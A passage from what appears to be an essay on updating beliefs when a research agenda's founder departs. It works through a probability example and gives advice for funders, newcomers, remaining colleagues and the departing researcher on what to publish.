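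3. What reasons and results did he publish? She judges the results 2.5 times as probable if the agenda is intractable, so her estimate falls from 30% to 15%. This is her independent impression. She then asks how much his departure adds for someone who already knows the results. She settles on a ratio of 1.3, which takes her to 12%.
4. Who stayed that knew as much as he did? Two of his four colleagues did. She raises her estimate only to 14%, because people who join an agenda usually believe in it already. *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* makes the same point about people who work in cryptocurrency.
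5. Were later departures independent? Two researchers at other organisations leave the following month. One had repeated the experiment on different models and also been disappointed, so the outsider applies a ratio of 1.5 and reaches 10%. The other had only read the founder's post, so she ignores that departure.
6. What would reopen the question? She writes down two things: a training method that makes agents ask in at least 70% of unfamiliar situations, and AI systems that can produce varied examples cheaply, which would shorten the eight years. She makes a note to check for both in a year.

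If she had applied the two-cause formula's ratio of 2.6 to each of the three departures and then counted the published results, she would have reached 1%. The ratios in the list are guesses, but to choose them she has to state how much each piece of news adds to what she already knew.

### Three people who reach the same estimate

A funder, a newcomer and one of the remaining colleagues could all agree on 10% and still have good reasons to act differently.

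The two colleagues who stayed ask the funder for a year's salary. She should find out whether anyone else would pay them and what else the money could buy. If the field is large and nobody else is doing this work, she might fund them for a year to test whether AI systems can produce the examples cheaply, since any later team would want to know. If she can afford only a few researchers in total, she should probably support something more promising. If that is why she refuses, she should tell the colleagues, so that other funders don't mistake her refusal for a judgment of their results.

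The longer a newcomer commits to the agenda, the more she loses if she is wrong about it. She could spend a month repeating the founder's test on a newer model, which would teach her useful skills and give everyone else an independent result. Starting a three-year project in a team that has just lost its most experienced member would be riskier. If she takes a job there anyway, she doesn't have to persuade herself that the agenda is likely to succeed. People can work wholeheartedly on a manager's plan without sharing the manager's beliefs, and she will find it easier to change her mind later if she has kept her work on the plan separate from her judgment of it.

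The colleague had seen the results before the founder left, so he has already taken them into account and should update less on the departure than an outsider would. He should ask the founder whether there was anything else, particularly failed variants that never reached the notes. His skills may be worth less on other projects, which gives him a reason to stay even if the agenda's chances are low. To make sure he isn't staying out of reluctance to quit, he could name a result that would make him stop and tell someone who will remind him.

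### What a departing proponent should publish

Most of the outsider's guesses concerned things the founder knew. He could have spared her many of them with a page or two that covered:

- what he is giving up, and which related work he still thinks worthwhile
- whether he thinks the agenda is impossible, too slow, beyond his team, or just less valuable than his next project
- his estimate of its chances when he started and now, with his independent impression stated separately
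- what he tried, including the failures he never wrote up
- any other reasons for leaving that he is willing to share
- which colleagues disagree with him, and why
- what result would bring him back

An account of what failed is the most useful thing an outsider can get from a departing proponent, because other researchers can build on it, as they did with obfuscated arguments. The next most useful is an estimate of the agenda's chance of success. An outsider would learn far more from "I put it at 10%, and my new job is worth more than that" than from "I have decided to move on".

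A departing proponent may have good reasons to leave some things out of his explanation. An illness is private, some results might help people build dangerous systems, and an exhausted researcher may not manage even two pages. He can at least say that he is leaving something out and whether it bears on the agenda's chances. One sentence is enough, such as "I left for personal reasons, and my estimate hasn't changed." He should write it before he starts raising money for something else, while he has less to gain from making the old agenda look hopeless.
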